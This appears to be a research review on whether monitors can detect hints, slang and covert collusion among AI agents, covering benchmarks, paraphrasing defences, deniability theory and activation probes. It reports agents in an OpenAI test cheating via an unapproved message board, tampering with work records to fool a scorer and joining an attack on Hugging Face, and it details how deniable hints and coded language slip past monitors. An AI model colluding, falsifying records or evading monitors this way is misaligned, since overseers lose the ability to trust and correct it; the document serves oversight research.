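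Of the statements that Gemini labelled deceptive, 91.2% were equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal talk, such as a player saying that it was near the storage room earlier but didn't really see what happened. Only 2.2% were outright falsehoods, such as a player claiming to have been in the medical bay the whole time when it was somewhere else killing a crewmate. Another 0.7% concealed relevant facts, and the rest were missing or impossible to classify.

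Equivocation didn't reliably help anyone win. It made up 93.4% of the deceptive statements in winning games and 90.5% in losing ones, and the mix of deception didn't differ significantly between the two. Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections (a correlation of 0.56), which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to suspicion. But players can speak only at meetings, and every ejection requires one, so games with more ejections probably had more talk of every kind.

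Gemini's labels also warrant some caution. On a sample of 50 statements, they matched human judgments 86% of the time, while two human coders agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Milkowski and Weninger also report deception rates for crewmates, who had no killings to hide, so some of what Gemini labelled equivocation may be a language model's ordinary hedging.

Even if every label is right, the study covers only half of deniable signaling, because an impostor that equivocates wants its listeners to learn as little as possible, while someone who hints needs at least one listener to understand. In *Who Else Is In?*, Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026) found that some models coordinated through hints in front of a model overseer in a game with fixed roles. The overseer usually recognised the hints but penalised them less than open proposals.

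### Plain talk on an unsanctioned message board

Agents outside such games have so far had less need to be subtle. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a large cybersecurity test with agents that it meant to keep isolated from each other. Many had tasks they could not complete honestly. Some of these agents began looking for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 ended up writing to each other on a message board that OpenAI had not approved.

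METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents wrote, based on more than 70,000 messages and files from about five days in July. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, examined them with a researcher from Redwood Research. On the first evening, many of the messages were questions and requests for help. In most of the later messages, agents shared information and ideas, usually about how to cheat. About 700 of the agents later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to find out how the test was scored.

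The purpose of the messages that METR describes is plain. In one, an agent names itself and the agent it is writing to, explains that its task seems impossible, and asks for details of the other agent's research. The message is hard to read because it is in capitals, with underscores between the words and many abbreviations, but someone who knew the abbreviations would find an ordinary request with no second meaning.

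The agents also developed their own terms, such as "poisoned" for an agent that had seen an answer in a way they thought disqualified it, and used words like HOLD and VETO to manage joint work. One agent organised the others and sent them hundreds of assignments. The agents could not have plausibly explained any of this as innocent.

The agents tried to conceal what they were doing by tampering with the records of their work, not by wording their messages carefully. They believed that an automated scorer would read those records to check how they had obtained their answers. An agent weighing its words like the driver in the cost model might have worried that the scorer would notice its messages too. But according to METR, the agents expected the scorer to look for the first place where the answer appeared, so they may not have worried about what else it would read.

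An overseer that read this board could have seen that something was wrong without any skill at interpreting implied meanings. But the volume of messages alone makes the board difficult for people to read. METR's investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable, and their data missed a small part of the communication. The newsletter Import AI (2026) has since noted the discovery of another message board used by OpenAI's agents, so the problem isn't confined to one incident.

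### Slang in a simulated world

Language is harder to oversee when it is clear to the agents but obscure to everyone else from the start. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated world, run by the AI company Emergence, as a way to study agents over weeks or months instead of minutes or hours. On 15 September 2026, the Guardian's Robert Booth reported that agents in this world had developed their own slang.

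SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), a blog post about the Guardian report, describes how the phrase "the ledger remembers" spread among the agents, who used it more than 5,000 times. The phrase meant that the group kept a record of each agent's actions and would consult it later. Tony Thorne, who directs a slang archive at King's College London, compared the transcripts to *Finnegans Wake*.

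The available accounts don't show agents choosing words to keep people from understanding them, though press coverage such as Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) made the agents' shared phrases sound like deliberate concealment. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, notes that Emergence followed eight small populations of agents and neither told them to invent expressions nor rewarded them for it. One agent would introduce a phrase, others would adopt it, and soon they were all using it without explanation.

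The phrases look opaque only to readers who missed the agents' earlier exchanges. *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow* (Downes, 2026) quotes an agent's remark about "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". Baronchelli explains that agents in one of the worlds used "cold hands" to mean independent reviewers, so the remark presumably describes a paper that three reviewers criticised and that improved with each review.

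This resembles the way a metaphor becomes a dictionary meaning. The first agent to hear about cold hands had to infer what the speaker meant, as with any implicature. After enough repetition, the phrase worked more like a codeword, and an outsider could no longer work out its meaning from general knowledge. A monitor that had followed the conversation from the start could have learned the phrase along with the agents, but one that read only a single late message would have had little chance of understanding it.

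Satya Nitta, Emergence's executive chair, similarly said that being able to observe agents is not the same as being able to understand them. Agents without a shared private vocabulary may be easier to understand, and Downes mentions that the slang was less common in groups that mixed different language models. A developer might therefore get clearer messages by building a team from several models, although mixed teams can still invent slang and hint in ordinary English.

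## How well can a monitor recognise implied meaning in text?

A monitor that has followed a conversation from the start and knows all its slang still has to work out what the speakers mean. Suppose two AI agents are preparing a software release. One asks whether the load test, which checks that the system can handle heavy traffic, will delay the release. The other replies, "Dana's on leave until Monday." Dana is the engineer who checks load test results. The reply might mean that the release has to wait for her, or that nobody will notice if the agents skip the test.

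A monitor reading this exchange has three separate tasks:

- Recover the implicature. The monitor has to see that the reply could be a suggestion to skip the test.
- Recognise whether the speaker intended it. The second agent may only have been explaining a delay.
- Judge whether it matters. If the load test is optional for small releases, even a deliberate suggestion to skip it is harmless.

A monitor can do well at one of these and badly at the next. Most published tests measure only the first.

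### Can language models work out what people imply?

*The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) tested models on 600 short exchanges in which the reply implies yes or no. In one, the question is "Did you leave fingerprints?" and the reply is "I wore gloves". For most models, the researchers completed each exchange once with "yes" and once with "no", and checked which version the model found more probable. Guessing would score 50%, and people averaged 86.2%. Without examples to learn from, models trained only to predict text scored between 51% and 61%. Some models further trained to follow varied instructions did much better, and the best of them, GPT-4, reached 82.3%.

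In *PILAPS*, Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026) tested eight newer models on the 718 yes-or-no exchanges from the same collection. Gemini-3.5-Flash scored 85.8% in English, about the same as people in the earlier study. The other seven scored between 63% and 75%, so a newer model isn't necessarily better at this than GPT-4 was. Cao and colleagues switched off or minimised the models' built-in reasoning, so the scores may understate what some of them can do. Prompting the models to think step by step raised scores on these exchanges by 4.5 percentage points on average.

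The same benchmark includes longer scenes from television comedies. In English, Gemini-3.5-Flash beat the average of ten native speakers on jokes, irony and remarks that flout one of Grice's maxims. The other seven models did worse than the native speakers, apart from one tie on irony. Cao and colleagues changed the characters' names and condensed the scenes to make them harder to recognise, but kept the wording of the dialogue, so a model trained on the scripts could still have had an advantage.

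Ordinary conversation seems to be harder. In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) asked models whether statements implied in real telephone calls and invented exchanges were true or false. In one call, a speaker says "We're close to the golf course", which implies that the family plays golf near home.

In *DRInQ*, Arai and Ren (2026) kept the words the same and changed the situation. For example, a father who asks his daughter "Have you done your homework?" while she is playing a video game is scolding her, but a panicked student who asks her classmates the same question means that she hasn't done hers. Models chose among five possible meanings for each situation.

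| Test | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no replies (Ruis and colleagues) | 86% | GPT-4, 82% |
| Yes-or-no replies (Cao and colleagues) | Not retested | Gemini-3.5-Flash, 86% |
| Flouted maxims in English TV dialogue (Cao and colleagues) | 79% | Gemini-3.5-Flash, 87% |
| Invented two-line exchanges (Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues) | 91% | GPT-5.4 Thinking, 81% |
| Real telephone calls (Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues) | 78% | Llama 3.3 70B, 60% |
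| Hard questions in varied situations (Arai and Ren) | 88% | OpenAI o3, 67% |

The last two rows probably make models look worse than they are. Arai and Ren chose their 400 hard questions partly because people had disagreed with the meaning GPT-4o intended when it wrote the situation, so the set favours questions on which a language model's judgment differs from a person's.

In the telephone test, Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues scored people and models differently. Human raters counted as recognising an implicature if they rated its likelihood above their own average rating, but a model had to judge the statement more likely true than false. A model that rarely rates unstated claims as probably true would therefore do badly, even if it could rank statements sensibly. The gap was smaller when the researchers asked only whether the likelihood estimate fell after the speaker added something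 that cancelled the implicature, with the best model right in 84% of cases and people in 92%. Neither comparison is precise, because there were only 50 telephone items, but an overseer would do better to collect a monitor's likelihood estimates than its true-or-false verdicts.

The benchmark also treats every such correction as honest, so a model scores points for accepting it. A monitor has to consider that a speaker may take back a hint because someone challenged it.

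Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also found that some models could answer without reading the message. Two of them got every "some, therefore not all" item right after the researchers removed the utterance and its context. These models relied on general knowledge of which statements are usually true. An overseer can run the same check on a monitor by deleting the suspicious message and having the monitor score the case again. If the score stays the same, it didn't depend on the message.

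Changing the prompt can improve how well a model understands implied meaning. Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025), in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, put a summary of theories such as Grice's into the prompt and had models reason through it. Scores rose by up to 9.6% compared with ordinary step-by-step prompting. For larger models, just naming the theories raised scores by about 1% to 3%.

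These results are weak evidence of whether a monitor can tell that a speaker intended a hint. Nearly all of the tests use only items written or chosen for their implied meaning, so a model never has to decide whether there is one. The *PILAPS* benchmark comes closer to testing this, with a set of short stories about people who mislead others to achieve a hidden goal. Gemini-3.5-Flash identified the intention in every English story, but it had four explanations to choose from, while a monitor has to think of the explanation itself.

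### Does coded political language show what monitors can do?

A dog whistle is an expression that sounds ordinary to most listeners but has a second, often hateful, meaning for an in-group. For example, some antisemites say "cosmopolitan" when they mean Jewish. A politician who uses the word can claim to have meant well-travelled people. Dog whistles are deniable in the same way as hints, but they also resemble codes, because a community has settled on the second meaning. A monitor can therefore learn them from a glossary, but a glossary won't cover a hint that depends on context, such as a mention of Dana's holiday between two agents with a deadline.

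*From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) compiled a glossary of 340 dog whistles and tested whether GPT-3 could explain them. When the prompt gave no sign that anything was hidden, only 8.5% of the answers contained the covert meaning. Adding a definition of dog whistles and the word "secretly" raised this to 54.3%. Across all the prompts, GPT-3 produced the covert meanings of 80% of the dog whistles at least once, so it often missed meanings that it could produce under a different prompt. It did better with terms from mainstream politics (56%) than with internet slang (29%).

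In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) tested models on 100 sentences, half of which contained a dog whistle. The models had to detect whether a dog whistle was present, identify it and explain it. The researchers also recruited 62 online workers, who chose terms and definitions from lists.

| Accuracy at each step | Online workers | GPT-4, no examples | Gemini, with examples |
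|---|---|---|---|
| Saying whether a dog whistle is present | 67% | 85% | 87% |
| Pointing to it | 49% | 60% | 76% |
| Explaining it | 47% | 55% | 74% |

GPT-4's accuracy falls by 25 points between the first step and the second. In many cases the model correctly said that a sentence contained a dog whistle but pointed to some other provocative phrase. An overseer who looked only at the alarm would think the monitor had understood the sentence. Asking the monitor for the phrase and its meaning as well takes little extra work and lets a person reject alarms that are right by accident.

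Both studies gave models terms that were already in a glossary. A monitor will also encounter new ones. *Making FETCH! Happen* (2024) notes that researchers had tested detection of new English dog whistles only on a small scale. *IYKYK* (2025) describes itself as the first in-depth look at whether language models can identify and decode the private language of extremist groups.

Recent results for newer models mostly concern related kinds of language. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested models on coded complaints in Chinese online reviews, such as the one in its title, and gave every model a definition and examples. Gemini-2.5-Flash found the most coded reviews but also produced more false positives. The reviews flagged by a small Qwen model were the most likely to be coded, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best balance. As with GPT-3, performance depended heavily on whether the model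 was told what to consider. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (2025) found that detection improved when the prompt explicitly told models to check for sarcasm and criticism.

Heavier disguise can also work against the speaker by making the message harder to understand. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) studied the altered wording people use to get past content moderation, testing seven language models on 700 examples at five levels of disguise. The models detected less of the heavily disguised language, but they also understood less of it. The cost model implies that the speaker gains from disguise only if the intended listener's understanding falls more slowly than the monitor's likelihood of acting. In a separate experiment with language models, Kaushik and colleagues found that indirect messages can meet this condition.

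### What does the monitor get to read?

A monitor can find the suspicious meaning in "Dana's on leave until Monday" only if it has several premises that the sentence doesn't state. The monitor's design determines how many of them it has.

| Premise | Filter on single messages | Reviewer with the whole conversation | Reviewer also told roles, incentives and options |
|---|---|---|---|
| The remark answers a question about the load test | Missing | Available | Available |
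| Dana is the person who checks the results | Missing | Missing, unless someone mentioned it | Available |
| Both agents get better scores if the release goes out on Friday | Missing | Missing, unless someone mentioned it | Available |
| The other agent can mark the test as done without running it | Missing | Missing, unless someone mentioned it | Available |
| The speaker wanted it to do that | Missing | Missing | Missing |

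A filter that checks messages one at a time has only a note about a colleague's holiday to work with, so it could catch this hint only by flagging every mention of leave. A reviewer with the whole conversation can reason, as Grice described, that the reply would be irrelevant unless Dana had something to do with the load test, so she probably does. But the reviewer would then naturally draw the innocent conclusion that the release will have to wait.

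The third reviewer has a description of each agent's job, incentives and capabilities, which the developer can supply from its own records without guessing at hidden goals. This description shows why the agents might want to skip the test and how they could do it, but not whether the speaker was suggesting it. Settling that may take evidence from outside the text, such as whether anyone ran the test.

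Experiments confirm that single-message filters miss coded language. Mendelsohn and colleagues replaced the names of groups in hateful messages with dog whistles, such as "cosmopolitan" for Jewish. A commercial toxicity filter then rated the messages far less toxic, although they meant the same thing to the in-group.

Kaushik and colleagues compared three types of monitor on the same conversations, in which two agents with a hidden aim tried to identify each other during an ordinary engineering discussion among three, five or seven agents. One monitor read each message in isolation, a second kept notes as it read, and a third read the whole public transcript afterwards. The researchers built each type from several models and tested them all on the conversations where the two agents had succeeded.

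The AUROC was below 0.70 in 24 of the 36 combinations of monitor and conversation type. At a 5% false-positive rate, the monitor caught fewer than half of the successful pairs in 31 of the 36. Kaushik and colleagues pay particular attention to Gemini agents that worked out how to signal without guidance. Against these agents, the nine monitors had AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.70 and caught between 17% and 45% of the successful pairs. These percentages are rough because only 45 pairs succeeded under those conditions.

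Monitors didn't reliably do better when they read more of the conversation. With the full transcript, a Gemini monitor caught 82% of successful pairs when the researchers had advised the agents on how to be deniable, but only 22% when the agents had worked out their own approach. For a Claude monitor, the figures were 78% and 38%. A developer who tests a monitor only on agents given such advice could greatly overestimate how well it works.

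The best evidence about a monitor that knows the agents' situation comes from a different experiment by Kaushik and colleagues, the fixed-role game, in which the overseer could see the roles, incentives and possible actions. The overseer tended to recognise hints but punish them lightly. It therefore succeeded at the first task, and perhaps the second, but acted as if hints mattered less. The extra information may explain why it recognised so much, but the game was also simpler than an engineering discussion and had one obvious scheme to look for. No published study seems to have given the same monitor the same conversations with and without this information. That comparison would show whether the information is worth collecting.

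Context also doesn't help a monitor recognise a message that depends on a secret key. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) reports that even strong Claude models needed a few examples of a type of hidden code before they could tell from transcripts which conversations contained it.

### What does rewriting a message remove?

An overseer can also change messages before they arrive, usually by having a trusted model paraphrase each one. This disrupts any code that depends on word choice. Anwar and colleagues point out that paraphrasing can shrink the gap between what a receiver and an outsider learn from a message, either by destroying information that only the receiver could use or by making it usable to the outsider too. In their coin-flip test, a paraphraser they had trained for this purpose reduced the gap. Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*,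 found that ordinary paraphrasing works less well against signals in broader patterns of reasoning, although a paraphraser given the strategy removed much of the signal.

Hints should mostly survive paraphrasing, as nondetachability predicts. A faithful paraphrase of the second agent's reply might be "Dana won't be back from her holiday before Monday". Every premise in the table above still applies, so a listener who would have understood the hint in the original should also understand it in the paraphrase.

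This prediction comes from theory, and it seems that no one has tested it directly on messages between AI agents. A simple test would be to send copies of the same agent either the original message or a paraphrase, and compare how often each group skips the load test. If the rates are similar, the paraphrase has preserved the hint.

A rewrite can remove a hint if it is not completely faithful. The rewriting model could replace the remark about Dana with "The load test results will be checked on Monday", which keeps the innocent meaning and drops the other one. An honest sender would lose nothing from this change. In other cases, the model would choose the wrong innocent meaning and pass on something the sender never said. The model might also spell out the hint, which would help a monitor but give the other agent an open proposal. An overseer who wants a spelled-out version should therefore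 send it only to the monitor.

Fixed message formats go further because they limit both hints and codes. Suppose agents can report on a release only by filling in three fields with four options each, such as "not started", "running", "passed" and "failed" for the load test. None of the 64 possible messages mentions Dana, and a code could carry at most six bits per message, enough to pick one item from a list of 64. Agents could still combine small signals across many messages, or hint through an unexpected choice, much as T-Mobile did with its bids after the FCC introduced click-box bidding.

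With a fixed format, agents can report only the problems that the designer expected. For example, an agent that notices the wrong settings on the test machine may have no field for reporting them. Adding a comment box solves this but lets the agents hint to each other again. A developer could send the comments to a person or a monitor instead of the other agent, but that slows the work down and someone has to read them. There seem to be no published measurements of how much useful communication a team of AI agents would lose with such a format, or how much hinting it would prevent.

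### Hidden meanings that aren't there

A monitor that looks hard enough for hints will find them in innocent conversation. In an example from Arai and Ren, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a language model chose the interpretation "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." Arai and Ren call this error malintent attribution and say it recurs. The model based its reading on one slightly negative detail, while people assumed good intentions unless something clearly suggested otherwise.

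In another example, a parent ignores a child's request for louder music, then sheepishly asks for the volume to be turned down. People understood this as a request for less noise, but the model interpreted it as an apology for not considering the child's love of music. The scene is compatible with that interpretation but doesn't give enough reason to believe it. A monitor that makes this kind of mistake would treat merely possible hints as real ones.

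This seems to conflict with the *PILAPS* results, where models' mistakes were mostly too literal. In the short invented stories in English, 79% of the errors that Cao and colleagues could classify came from taking a remark at face value. Differences between the tests probably explain part of the conflict. When every item has a non-literal answer, looking for one is never a mistake, so the test reveals literal errors but hides most over-reading. Arai and Ren offered several implied meanings for each question, only one of which the situation supported. The same model could both miss real hints and see hints that aren't there.

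In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) measured false alarms directly. They had small language models answer questions and made half of the answers manipulative in one of ten ways, such as false claims of authority or deliberately vague language. Other models then judged whether each answer was manipulative. Some judges were told which type to look for, some were given definitions of all ten, and some were told only to look for manipulation.

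| What the judge knew | GPT-5.4: false alarms | GPT-5.4: missed | o3: false alarms | o3: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The type to look for | 11% | 18% | 10% | 22% |
| Definitions of all ten types | 21% | 18% | 13% | 33% |
| Only that there might be manipulation | 10% | 27% | 3% | 52% |

Both models caught more manipulation with the list of ten definitions than with the general instruction, but their false-positive rates also rose by about ten percentage points. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern. An overseer who gives a monitor a long list of possible hints should expect a similar tradeoff. Whether the list is worth using depends on how common hints are and how much harm each false alarm does.

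Models also differed greatly in how readily they flagged answers as manipulative. With only the general instruction, Claude Opus 4 missed 2% of the manipulative answers but flagged 66% of the innocent ones. Gemma3-12B flagged 90% of the innocent answers, which makes its flags almost useless. More reasoning didn't reliably help. Srivastav and colleagues read QwQ-32B's written reasoning and found that it often reasoned its way to the conclusion that manipulative answers were harmless.

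Some of these false alarms may be correct detections. An answer written to avoid one kind of manipulation could contain another, and Srivastav and colleagues acknowledge that a judge who noticed it would be marked wrong under their labels. Their judges also looked for manipulation of users in single answers, and the rates could be higher or lower for hints between agents. But the manipulation in this test was deliberately obvious, so there is little reason to expect subtler cases to be easier to judge.

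Instructions can make a model more or less suspicious. Arai and Ren tried prompts that told models to interpret speakers charitably, to avoid reading in more than the situation supported, or to reason as a cooperative listener would. These prompts helped small models but made little difference to larger ones. GPT-5-nano's accuracy on the full set of questions rose from 41% to 73%. Interpreting speakers charitably is risky for a monitor, because a speaker who wants deniability is counting on it. The instruction not to read in too much seems safer, since it limits the model to what the evidence supports without telling it to assume that the speaker is honest.

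To measure how much a monitor reads into innocent text, a developer needs innocent conversations that resemble collusive ones. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* tests several kinds, including groups that coordinate honestly in private and agents that refuse an instruction to collude. It mainly reports how much collusion the monitors catch when they raise one false alarm per hundred innocent episodes. Tests for hints could also borrow Arai and Ren's method of keeping the words fixed and changing the situation. A monitor could read "Dana's on leave until Monday" once in a team whose agents can skip the load test, and once in a team where the software blocks every release until the test has run. If its suspicion score is equally high in both, the monitor is ignoring the situation.

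## What can a monitor learn from actions, patterns and model internals?

The remark about Dana's holiday does no harm unless someone skips the load test. An overseer who can't tell what the remark meant can still check whether the test ran. But actions can have innocent explanations too. An agent that skipped the test may have thought the change was too small to need one. Whether that is believable depends on what else the agent knew.

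### Which actions can an innocent reason cover?

Cheng, Kim and Tam (2026), in *Secret Communication with Plausible Deniability*, treat this as a mathematical problem. In their model, a sender passes information to a receiver, who then acts while an observer watches. All three see some public news. The observer also sees the sender's message but doesn't know how it relates to the news, so the message may tell the receiver more than it tells the observer. Cheng and colleagues impose two conditions:

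- Secrecy: the message on its own tells the observer nothing about the true state of affairs, because it is equally likely whatever that state is.
- Plausible deniability: whatever the receiver does, the public news alone could have led someone to do the same, given preferences that the observer can't rule out.

Here the receiver needs deniability for her actions. The observer knows only two things about her preferences: she chooses higher actions when she expects a better state, and she would take a certain default action if she had no news.

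The result depends on whether the news is directional, meaning that it only becomes more likely, or only becomes less likely, as the state improves. Suppose an investor owns shares in a company whose prospects are equally likely to be poor, fair or excellent, and she keeps them if there is no news. The company then publishes good sales figures, which appear 20% of the time if prospects are poor, 40% if fair and 70% if excellent (probabilities taken from one of the paper's examples). The news is therefore directional. It raises the chance of excellent prospects from 33% to about 54% and lowers the chance of poor ones to about 15%.

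Now suppose the investor also gets a hidden tip. If the tip is encouraging, she buys a lot of shares. If it suggests that the figures are exaggerated, she buys a few or none. The observer can explain any of these choices as boldness or caution. But no attitude to risk explains a sale, because if she was content to keep her shares before the good news, she has even less reason to sell them afterwards.

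Cheng and colleagues' first theorem generalises this. Deniability limits a hidden message's effect only when the public news is directional. In that case, the news and the message together must point the same way as the news alone, so the message can strengthen or weaken the receiver's response but can't reverse it. If the message must also be secret, the most it can reveal after directional news is whether the state lies above or below some cutoff.

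Non-directional news imposes no such limit. Suppose the company announces that it has put all its resources into one new product, which makes both excellent and poor prospects more likely. One investor might buy for the possible gains, and another might sell to avoid the possible losses. The observer can find an innocent reason for either choice, so a hidden tip could prompt either one and still be deniable.

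A monitor also has to check that an innocent reason is true. Cheng and colleagues discuss Martha Stewart, who sold all her shares in the drug company ImClone shortly before bad news about it became public. She said she had already agreed to sell if the price fell below $60. This could have explained the sale without a tip, because the price was public. But according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, she had made up the agreement. When an AI agent gives this kind of excuse, a monitor can check the logs to see whether the agent had adopted the rule before it acted.

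The theorem suggests how an overseer might review the software release. If the change is recorded as tiny, an honest agent might test less than usual, and a hint could reduce the testing further without anyone noticing. If the change is recorded as affecting customers' payments, an honest agent should test at least as much as usual. If an agent tests less, nothing in the record justifies it, and the overseer can see this without interpreting any messages. This check would miss every hint that pushes an agent further in a direction it already had reason to go.

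The observer in the model is also weaker than many real overseers, because he judges only one decision by someone whose preferences he doesn't know. If he saw the investor buy ten shares after one good report and ten thousand after an identical one, he couldn't explain both purchases by the same attitude to risk. He would have more reason to suspect her if her largest purchases kept coming just before the best results. A developer can also learn an AI agent's preferences directly by rerunning it without the suspicious message.

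Someone who acts on hidden information isn't necessarily doing anything wrong. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a compliance officer who investigates misconduct after a confidential report. To protect the employee who reported it from retaliation, the officer may want the investigation to look justified by what he knew before the report.

The model's secret messages resemble codes more than hints, because the sender and receiver both know how the message relates to the news. But the theorem about actions doesn't depend on secrecy, so it would also apply to a tip given as a hint. For deniability in conversation itself, Cheng and colleagues point to Antic and colleagues (2025), who study people exchanging information in front of an observer whose interests partly conflict with theirs.

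### Which patterns across agents can a monitor test?

A pattern of actions can be suspicious even when each action looks innocent, as when an investor's purchases keep anticipating a company's results. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, proposes looking for such patterns across groups of AI agents. The agents belong to different companies and meet on shared systems, such as a marketplace where they bid for contracts. No company can look inside another's models, so the monitor has only the agents' messages, tool use and timing, and it may not see all of these.

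Ghanem's design combines several tests:

- Does what one agent writes help to predict an outcome, such as who wins the contract, over many runs? The measure is mutual information, which is zero if the two are unrelated and rises as one tells more about the other.
- Does it matter which agent is which? The monitor shuffles the agents' names in the record many times and compares the real record with the shuffled ones.
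- Do the agents' words differ statistically from those in ordinary messages of the same kind?
- Are there unusual regularities in when the agents act, or in the order and content of their tool calls?

In a hypothetical example of the shuffling test, two agents approve each other's code 95% of the time. In the shuffled records, their approval rate averages 80%, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The actual rate is 3.75 standard deviations above that average, which would be very unlikely if the names made no difference. But a team of 16 agents contains 120 pairs. A monitor that tested every pair at a false-positive rate of 1% would flag about one innocent pair per round of testing, so it needs a stricter threshold for each pair.

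Statistics about words or timing will rarely reveal a hint, because the speaker uses ordinary words at an ordinary moment. Ghanem says the hardest case is agents that communicate by choosing which true things to mention, since this leaves few traces. The remark about Dana fits that description. Measuring mutual information could still expose such remarks if they regularly preceded skipped tests, but this requires many runs in which the same thing happens, so it would miss a pair of agents that hints only once, about one release.

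There is also a general limit on what such tests can detect. It depends on the total variation distance between innocent and colluding behaviour, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any event the monitor could observe:

share of collusion caught ≤ false-positive rate + total variation distance

If the distance is 0.1 and the false-positive rate is 1%, no monitor can catch more than 11% of the collusion. Catching more at that false-positive rate requires more evidence, such as longer records, more runs or access to something the monitor couldn't see before.

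Ghanem planned to test the detector at false-positive rates of 1% and 0.1%, but the paper reports no measured detection rates. It labels the numbers in its results tables as illustrative placeholders, to be replaced with real measurements. The design is plausible and the account of its limits is sound, but the paper doesn't yet show how well the detector works.

### Agents can agree for innocent reasons

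Copies of one model tend to make the same choices, and agents may behave alike because they have the same task. If two agents read a report of a failed test, they may both oppose the release within a minute of each other, in similar words. A monitor that treated all agreement as suspicious would flag some of the best teams.

The monitor therefore needs a comparison group of honest agents that share as much as possible with the suspects, including the model, instructions, task and information. Ghanem's design scores many episodes from these honest agents and sets the alarm threshold so that only the permitted share exceeds it. This takes a lot of episodes, because with only 1,000 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold depends on the one or two highest scores.

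The shuffling test assumes that honest agents are interchangeable. If one agent specialises in security, its approvals will differ from the other agents' for good reason, and the monitor could mistake the difference for signaling. To avoid this, the monitor can shuffle names only among agents with the same role.

A developer can separate shared habits from communication by running the same agents on the same task without letting them exchange messages. If they agree just as often, they didn't need the messages. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* considers a definition of collusion based on this idea, under which agents collude only if they would have stopped the harmful behaviour without certain messages. It adopts a weaker definition, which requires communication and harmful actions but no proof that the communication caused the actions, because an overseer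 can't always rerun events.

A poor comparison group can make a useless detector look good. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* reports a test on simulated committees in which some agents were instructed to collude. A detector given only the length of each message, the speaking order, the number of messages and the size of the committee separated colluders from ordinary members with an AUROC of 0.88. The AUROC fell to 0.54, little better than guessing, when the comparison group was agents that had received the same instruction and refused it.

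### Can activation probes find colluding agents?

The developer of a system can look inside its models as well as at their behaviour. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations. To build a probe, researchers collect activations from agents that colluded and agents that didn't, then fit a formula that separates the two groups as well as possible. The formula gives any new agent a score, which is higher when its activations look more like a colluder's.

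Probing a model's activations could help detect hints, because a remark meant as a hint may match an innocent one word for word. An agent that mentions Dana's absence to suggest skipping the test might have different activations from one that mentions it only to explain a delay. No published study seems to have tested a probe on such a pair of remarks, but researchers have tested probes on other kinds of collusion.

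*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* introduces NARCBench, a benchmark for probes that monitor several agents at once. It has three parts:

- CORE has 50 scenarios in 17 fields, including medicine and finance. Four agents discuss a choice between two options and vote. In half of the 100 runs, two of them have agreed in a private channel to push the worse option.
- TRANSFER has 72 runs in six different settings, such as sabotaging a code review or slanting a news story.
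- STEGO has 40 runs of a blackjack game. In half of them, two players use a code they have agreed on in private.

The researchers trained probes only on CORE. To test them there, they held out one field at a time, and they then applied the same probes to the other two parts without further training. Each agent got its own score, so the researchers also needed a way to turn four scores into one verdict on the group. They tried five:

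| Method | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | The highest score of any agent |
| Deception Split | The average of the two highest scores minus the average of the two lowest |
| Asymmetry Probe | A combination of the spread, the range, the average and the Deception Split |
| Sorted Concatenation | All four agents' activations, arranged from most to least suspicious |
| Activation Alignment | How similar the agents' activations are to each other |

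For example, if four agents scored 2.1, 1.7, 0.2 and −0.4, Peak Suspicion would be 2.1 and the Deception Split would be 2.0. Peak Suspicion suits a group with one obvious offender, while the Deception Split suits a group that divides into two camps. To use the Deception Split, however, the monitor needs to know how many colluders there are.

The researchers tested four models whose weights are public. The table gives the AUROC of the worst and best methods for each.

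| Model and size in billions of parameters | CORE | TRANSFER | STEGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, 70 | 0.97 to 1.00 | 0.73 to 0.93 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Qwen3, 32 | 1.00 | 0.48 to 0.88 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled), 32 | 0.95 to 1.00 | 0.58 to 0.86 | 0.76 to 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS, 20 | 0.91 to 1.00 | 0.56 to 0.72 | 0.40 to 0.99 |

Detection was best for the largest model and worst for the smallest, but four models are too few to show that size was the reason. GPT-OSS refused to collude, or failed to do so properly, in three of the six TRANSFER settings, so its TRANSFER figures come from the other three.

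The best figure in each cell somewhat overstates the performance a developer can expect, because a developer has to choose a method before knowing which will work. Activation Alignment was the best method for GPT-OSS on both TRANSFER and STEGO, but the worst for DeepSeek-R1 on both. The researchers expected this kind of result, arguing that no test is likely to be best for every number of colluders and every strength of signal.

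The methods also performed much worse when false alarms were strictly limited. On TRANSFER, the best method caught 38% of colluding groups at a false-positive rate of 1%. That figure is rough because TRANSFER has only about 36 honest runs, so a single false alarm gives a rate of nearly 3%.

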